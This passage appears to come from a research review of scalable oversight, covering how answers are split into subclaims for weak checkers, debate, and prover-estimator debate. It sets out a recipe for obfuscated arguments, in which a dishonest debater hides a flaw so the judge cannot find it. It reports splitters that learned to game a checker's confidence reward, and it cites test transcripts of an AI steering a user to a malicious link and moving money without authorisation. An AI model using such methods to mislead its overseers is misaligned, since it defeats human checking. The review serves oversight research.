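| FACTS Search (looking up facts) | 20 | 45.0% | 30.0% | 55.0% | 48.6% |
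| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 37.5% | 62.5% | 62.5% | 0.5% |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11 | 0% | 0% | 18.2% | 32.6% |
| BIG-Bench (mostly puzzles) | 46 | 28.3% | 26.1% | 26.1% | 23.0% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate science) | 12 | 50.0% | 33.3% | 8.3% | 21.2% |
| Detecting deception (three datasets) | 17 | 52.9% | 82.4% | 0% | about 5% |
| All | 122 | 35.2% | 37.7% | 29.5% | 20.0% |

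Overall, the subtasks made the results worse than those of people or the AI alone. The question sets were small, so the gains on FACTS Search and Humanity's Last Exam were two questions each, and the loss on GPQA was five.

The FACTS Search result is the best evidence that this arrangement can help. Many of its questions require several separate facts, such as who took office in the year that something else happened. The model identified which facts it was unsure of, and people could look them up one at a time.

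The method beat unaided people by 25 points on QuALITY mainly because it replaced their answers with the model's. People received almost none of the subtasks, and the method was only as accurate as the AI alone.

A splitter can misunderstand the purpose of the check, as happened in the deception tasks, where people had to decide whether an AI assistant in a transcript was behaving suspiciously. In one transcript, an assistant posing as a tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini produced ten subtasks on topics such as weeds, groundcover and keeping cats away. None addressed whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. In another transcript, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 subtasks about spreadsheet columns and payment checks, then answered them all itself.

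The paper's detailed results show that accuracy on deception detection fell to zero on all three datasets, from 57%, 17% and 100% for unaided people. The main text gives the effect as "+0pp", which suggests no change. Guessing yes or no would have got about half of the 17 questions right, so some of the final answers may not have addressed the question.

Asking people only about the subtasks on which the model was unsure also leaves its confident mistakes uncorrected. On some GPQA questions, the model was at least 90% confident in every subtask, so it sent none to people, and its final answer was wrong. On the deception datasets, its confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

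Xu and colleagues are also inconsistent about what people saw. They write that the interface displayed the AI's proposed answer to each subtask, but their analysis assumes that people answered without seeing it. People strongly over-rely on AI verdicts, so if they saw the proposed answers, their own answers may have been less independent than the analysis assumes.

In most of these tasks, people and the model were answering a question together, not checking a finished answer. The deception tasks are closer to checking, because a third model divided transcripts produced by other AI systems. Xu and colleagues suggest having the splitter include a question about whether the assistant's behaviour fits its stated goal in these tasks. A simpler precaution for any splitter would be to include the original question as one of the pieces.

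### Arguments in which nobody can find the flaw

In the cases so far, the pieces omit the error or hide it among safe claims. An answerer can also include the error but make it too hard to find. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) called this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Barnes and Christiano found it while testing debate, a proposed method for supervising AI systems that are too capable for people to check directly. Two AI systems defend different answers and break their arguments into smaller claims. They then keep breaking down one disputed claim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. In the tests, the two researchers had people play both the debaters and the judges, mostly on physics questions.

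If one debater divides the argument into pieces and the other chooses which piece to attack, the dishonest debater should lose, because its opponent will choose the piece that contains the flaw. This works only if the opponent knows where the flaw is.

Barnes and Christiano illustrate the problem with RSA-2048, a number used as a challenge in cryptography. Mathematical tests show that it has prime factors, but nobody has found them. A dishonest debater who claims that it has none can divide the claim in two:

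1. It has no prime factor smaller than X.
2. It has no prime factor larger than X.

At least one of these must be false, but the opponent cannot tell which without factoring the number. Dividing each range again only repeats the problem. Barnes and Christiano consider this example too simple to fool a judge in practice, because the honest debater might persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than checking the test. They were more worried about the physics debates, where they could build such arguments for every question they studied. Their recipe is roughly as follows:

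1. Take the answer you have to defend, and find a related claim that is probably true if the answer is right and about 50% likely to be true if it is wrong.
2. Argue that the claim is true and supports the answer.
3. Repeat with further claims. Eventually you are either defending something true or have a collection of false claims from which you can argue for almost anything.

The judge then sees a long argument in which almost every step is correct. One debater insists that it probably has no flaw, and the other that it must have one somewhere. An honest argument can look much the same, because it may also be long and depend on every step.

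Even a judge who checks each step perfectly can miss an error if nobody can say where to look. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong and the judge has time to check only 20, the chance of finding the error is 2%. Barnes and Christiano conclude that one can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a checker to find a single flaw, or robust enough that a few flaws would not overturn it.

This problem affects answers with more pieces than the checker can examine. A checker who can examine all ten claims in a short answer avoids it, as does a program like Lean, which can test every step of even a very long proof.

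It also weakens the case for letting the answerer choose the pieces, which assumes that the answerer can show the checker its actual reasons. A model may know something through patterns or concepts that it cannot put into a short argument a person could follow. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* notes that an argument a person can judge may be too long for the AI to write out, even when the AI's own computation is short. An honest answerer may therefore have to construct a different argument for the conclusion it has already reached, as Kim and Lee's translator did for another model's answers, and it might not know where the errors in that argument are.

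Barnes and Christiano did find a way to deal with false links. A dishonest debater could make several true claims that were misleading together, and the opponent, who had to dispute one of them, had nothing false to attack. Barnes and Christiano added a question to each round about which answer was better given all the claims, so the opponent could dispute the inference itself. In the drug D answer, the fifth claim, that the regulator approved the drug because of the 2019 trial, likewise gives the checker a link to dispute.

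### Asking for probabilities instead of the flaw

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, propose a debate in which the honest side no longer has to locate the flaw. One AI, the prover, answers the question and divides its argument. The other, the estimator, only estimates how likely each piece is to be true. A simplified version works like this:

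1. The prover gives its answer, and the estimator gives the probability that the correct answer is yes.
2. The prover divides its argument into subclaims.
3. The estimator gives probabilities for the subclaims.
4. The prover picks one subclaim and bets that the estimate for it is too high or too low.
5. The prover divides that subclaim again, and the process repeats until a person can judge the piece that is left.

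For a bet that the estimate is too low, the payoff is:

prover's gain = stake × (result − estimate)

The result is 1 if the claim turns out to be true and 0 otherwise. A bet that the estimate is too high reverses the sign. Before the last round, the result comes from the estimator's probabilities for the smaller pieces, so the prover wins by exposing inconsistencies between those probabilities. In the last round, a person supplies the result. The stakes grow from round to round.

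Suppose a dishonest argument has ten subclaims, one of them is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each subclaim a probability of 0.9. If the prover picks one at random, bets that 0.9 is too low, and a person judges the subclaim immediately, the prover gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 once. With a stake of 1, its average gain is:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

The prover gains nothing by hiding the flaw so well that even the prover cannot find it. An honest prover that knows all ten subclaims are true would gain 0.1 every time.

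Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about the full version. An honest prover with a suitable argument can make a profit against any estimator. And for any dishonest prover, there is an estimator that needs only a limited multiple of the prover's computing power to keep its gains small. The proof rests on several assumptions:

- **The prover can answer its own subclaims.** An honest prover must be able to give the correct answer to every question that its way of dividing the problem could raise.
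- **The argument is stable.** If each subclaim has a chance of at most ε of being wrong, the chance that the conclusion changes must be at most ρ × ε, for a modest number ρ.
- **Each split has few pieces.** The estimator's computing cost grows with 2^(3q), where q is the number of pieces per split. This factor is 64 for two pieces and more than a billion for ten.
- **The person judges the last piece correctly.**

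Stability is the most restrictive of these assumptions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most studies find a drug effective, when two thirds of them do. A quarter of the favourable studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4 however many studies there are. By the same definition, a conclusion that depends on all ten of its subclaims being true has a ρ of 10, because ten separate 1% risks of error can add up to 10%.

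The method saves much work only when ρ is far smaller than the number of pieces, so it suits conclusions with plenty of independent evidence better than proofs in which every step is essential. If the prover can find only unstable ways to divide a true argument, the protocol rejects it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept these rejections because the protocol can't tell such arguments from obfuscated false ones.

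The first version of the paper defined stability in a way that caused a mistake in the main theorem, which the July 2026 version corrects. The theorem describes idealised players, and experiments are needed to find out whether language models learn to play this way. The weak checker, in this report's sense, is the person who judges the last piece. The estimator doesn't qualify because it needs more computing power than the prover.

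### Questions from the checker's side

A checker can write its own questions instead of relying on the answerer's pieces. Political fact-checks show how much these questions can add. For *Generating Literal and Implied Subquestions to Fact-check Complex Claims*, annotators read political claims and professional fact-checkers' explanations of their verdicts, then wrote yes-or-no questions that the explanations answered.

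One claim, from a Facebook post, was that the US politician Nancy Pelosi had bought $1.25 million in Tesla stock the day before President Biden signed an order for all federal vehicles to be electric. A literal question is whether she bought the stock that day. An implied question is whether the purchase was improper insider trading, which the post never states. A splitter that only divides the text would not produce the implied question, although it may matter most to a reader. In a sample of 100 claims, about a third of the questions were implied.

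The researchers then trained a model to write the questions and counted how many of the annotators' questions it recovered:

| What the model received | Literal questions recovered | Implied questions recovered |
|---|---|---|
| The claim and basic details such as the speaker and date | 74% | 18% |
| The same, plus the fact-checkers' explanation | 95% | 50% |

The model dates from 2022, and a current one would probably do better. But the explanation had a large effect, which suggests the main obstacle was missing information, not an inability to write questions. More than three quarters of the implied questions depended on background knowledge or the claim's context.

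A weak checker who has only the answer is in a similar position to the model that had only the claim, and would probably ask better questions after reading some of the evidence. For instance, a checker who first read the report of the drug D trial would learn that the investigators had stopped it early, and could then ask why the answer did not mention this.

It also helps to have more than one person write the questions. When two annotators read the same explanation, an average of 18.4% of one person's questions had no equivalent in the other's list.

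People seem to like receiving evidence as questions and answers. In *Generating Fact Checking Briefs* (2020), crowdworkers rated question-and-answer briefs helpful twice as often as briefs made up of passages, and some said they had learned from a brief what to search for. These ratings don't measure how accurate the crowdworkers' verdicts were. The researchers also trained a model to write the questions. It worked best when it wrote them one at a time and had information about who made the claim.

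Questions can miss things too. Roy Dipta and Ferraro gave models both the claim and the evidence and had them write questions. According to an AI judge, the questions covered 87% to 89% of the claims that other researchers had extracted from the same Wikipedia sentences. No question would have tested for an error in the remaining 11% to 13%. A question can also assume that a false part of the claim is true, as the one about a Bollywood film winning an Oscar in 1928 did.

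### Splitters trained to suit a checker

A splitter can also learn from an automatic checker which pieces that checker handles well. *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* (Lu, Ziems and colleagues, 2025) found that checkers differ in the size of claim they judge most confidently. One based on Llama 3 8B was most confident about claims with a single fact, while a version of the T5 model was most confident about claims with four facts.

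Lu and colleagues therefore trained a small network to decide whether to split each claim in two, and whether to split the results again. It earned a reward if the checker became more confident, where:

confidence = |P(true) − P(false)|

They report that accuracy improved by 0.12 on a scale from 0 to 1, but this figure applies only to claims from PerplexityAI. They write that on ChatGPT's claims, the checker became much more confident but hardly more accurate. Their detailed results look worse. Accuracy on ChatGPT's claims with two or four facts averaged about 0.63 with the trained splitter and 0.74 with the four other splitting methods.

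A change in strictness could explain both results. The checker accepted a claim only if every piece passed. With several of the other methods, accuracy on four-fact claims was exactly 83.5% for ChatGPT and 39.2% for PerplexityAI. These methods would all score the same if the checker rejected every claim, because accuracy would then equal the share of false claims. If the trained splitter made the checker more lenient, accuracy would rise on PerplexityAI's claims, which were mostly true, and fall on ChatGPT's, which were mostly false.

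A later test supports the same conclusion. *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* applied Lu and colleagues' method to long answers from Microsoft's Copilot. The method split the answers into fewer than two pieces each, on average. The checker accepted 94% of the supported answers but caught only 8% of the unsupported ones.

The *Distill and Align* team trained its own splitter with a different reward. The splitter gained when the checker's verdict matched the correct one, not simply when the checker was confident. An AI judge also scored each piece against a checklist, which asked, for example, whether the piece kept the necessary qualifiers and added nothing new. The team compared training with and without the checklist, using F1 to measure the final verdicts:

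| Splitter | F1 on PerplexityAI biographies | F1 on FELM | Pieces per FELM answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without training | 67.5 | 68.6 | 5.1 |
| Trained on the checker's verdicts | 72.7 | 64.9 | 3.4 |
| Trained on verdicts, the checklist and worked examples | 73.2 | 67.2 | 5.2 |

(All the trained splitters also earned a reward for correct formatting.)

Training the splitter only on the checker's verdicts improved results on text like the training data but worsened them on other text, partly because the splitter made fewer, larger pieces. The full method recovered most of the loss on FELM, though it still did slightly worse there than the untrained splitter. With a checker not used in training, the full method raised balanced accuracy on four of six test sets.

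These experiments show that the pieces a checker prefers are not always the ones that help it reach correct verdicts. Rewarding a splitter for the checker's confidence can favour pieces that the checker accepts easily, whether or not they are true. Training an answerer to pass checks carries a similar risk. Rewarding correct verdicts is safer, but someone first has to establish which verdicts are correct.

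### What a direct comparison would need

None of these studies compares all three arrangements on the same answers. *Distill and Align* comes closest, but every splitter it tested was a third model. It tested eight splitters on answers from ChatGPT, PerplexityAI and Copilot, and the average balanced accuracy ranged from 64.3% to 71.4%. With the same instructions, increasing the splitter's size from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters raised balanced accuracy only slightly, from 68.5% to 70.5%.

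A direct comparison would start with a fixed set of answers whose errors the researchers already know. Some answers should contain a false claim, others a false link, and others a misleading omission. The omissions are needed to test the main advantage of letting the checker ask questions, which is that it can ask about something the answer never mentions. The answerer would also have to divide its answers twice, once honestly and once with instructions to get wrong answers accepted. Without both conditions, the test could not show whether the answerer's knowledge of the answer helps more than its opportunity to mislead hurts.

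The first stage would not need any checkers. Researchers could count how many of the known errors are still visible in each set of pieces or questions. This count would measure coverage directly and would be easy to repeat with many answerers and splitters.

The second stage would test whether weak checkers find the visible errors. Every checker should have the same total time, including any time spent writing questions. The number of pieces should be similar in each arrangement, because it affects accuracy regardless of who chooses them. Checkers should not see an AI's verdicts, and the test should include enough correct answers to measure false alarms.

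Researchers would need about 390 independent verdicts on wrong answers for each arrangement to have an 80% chance of noticing a rise in detection from 70% to 80% between any two of the three arrangements. This is more than the 290 needed to compare two layouts, because a difference is more likely to appear by chance when there are three comparisons. They would need the same number again for the dishonest answerer.

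A fourth arrangement would be worth testing. The checker would write a few questions before seeing the answer, the answerer would then supply its own pieces with their sources, and the checker would judge both. The answerer could contribute what it knows about its answer without deciding everything the checker looks at. For drug D, a patient who wrote "Is it safe?" beforehand would notice that none of the answerer's pieces dealt with the question.
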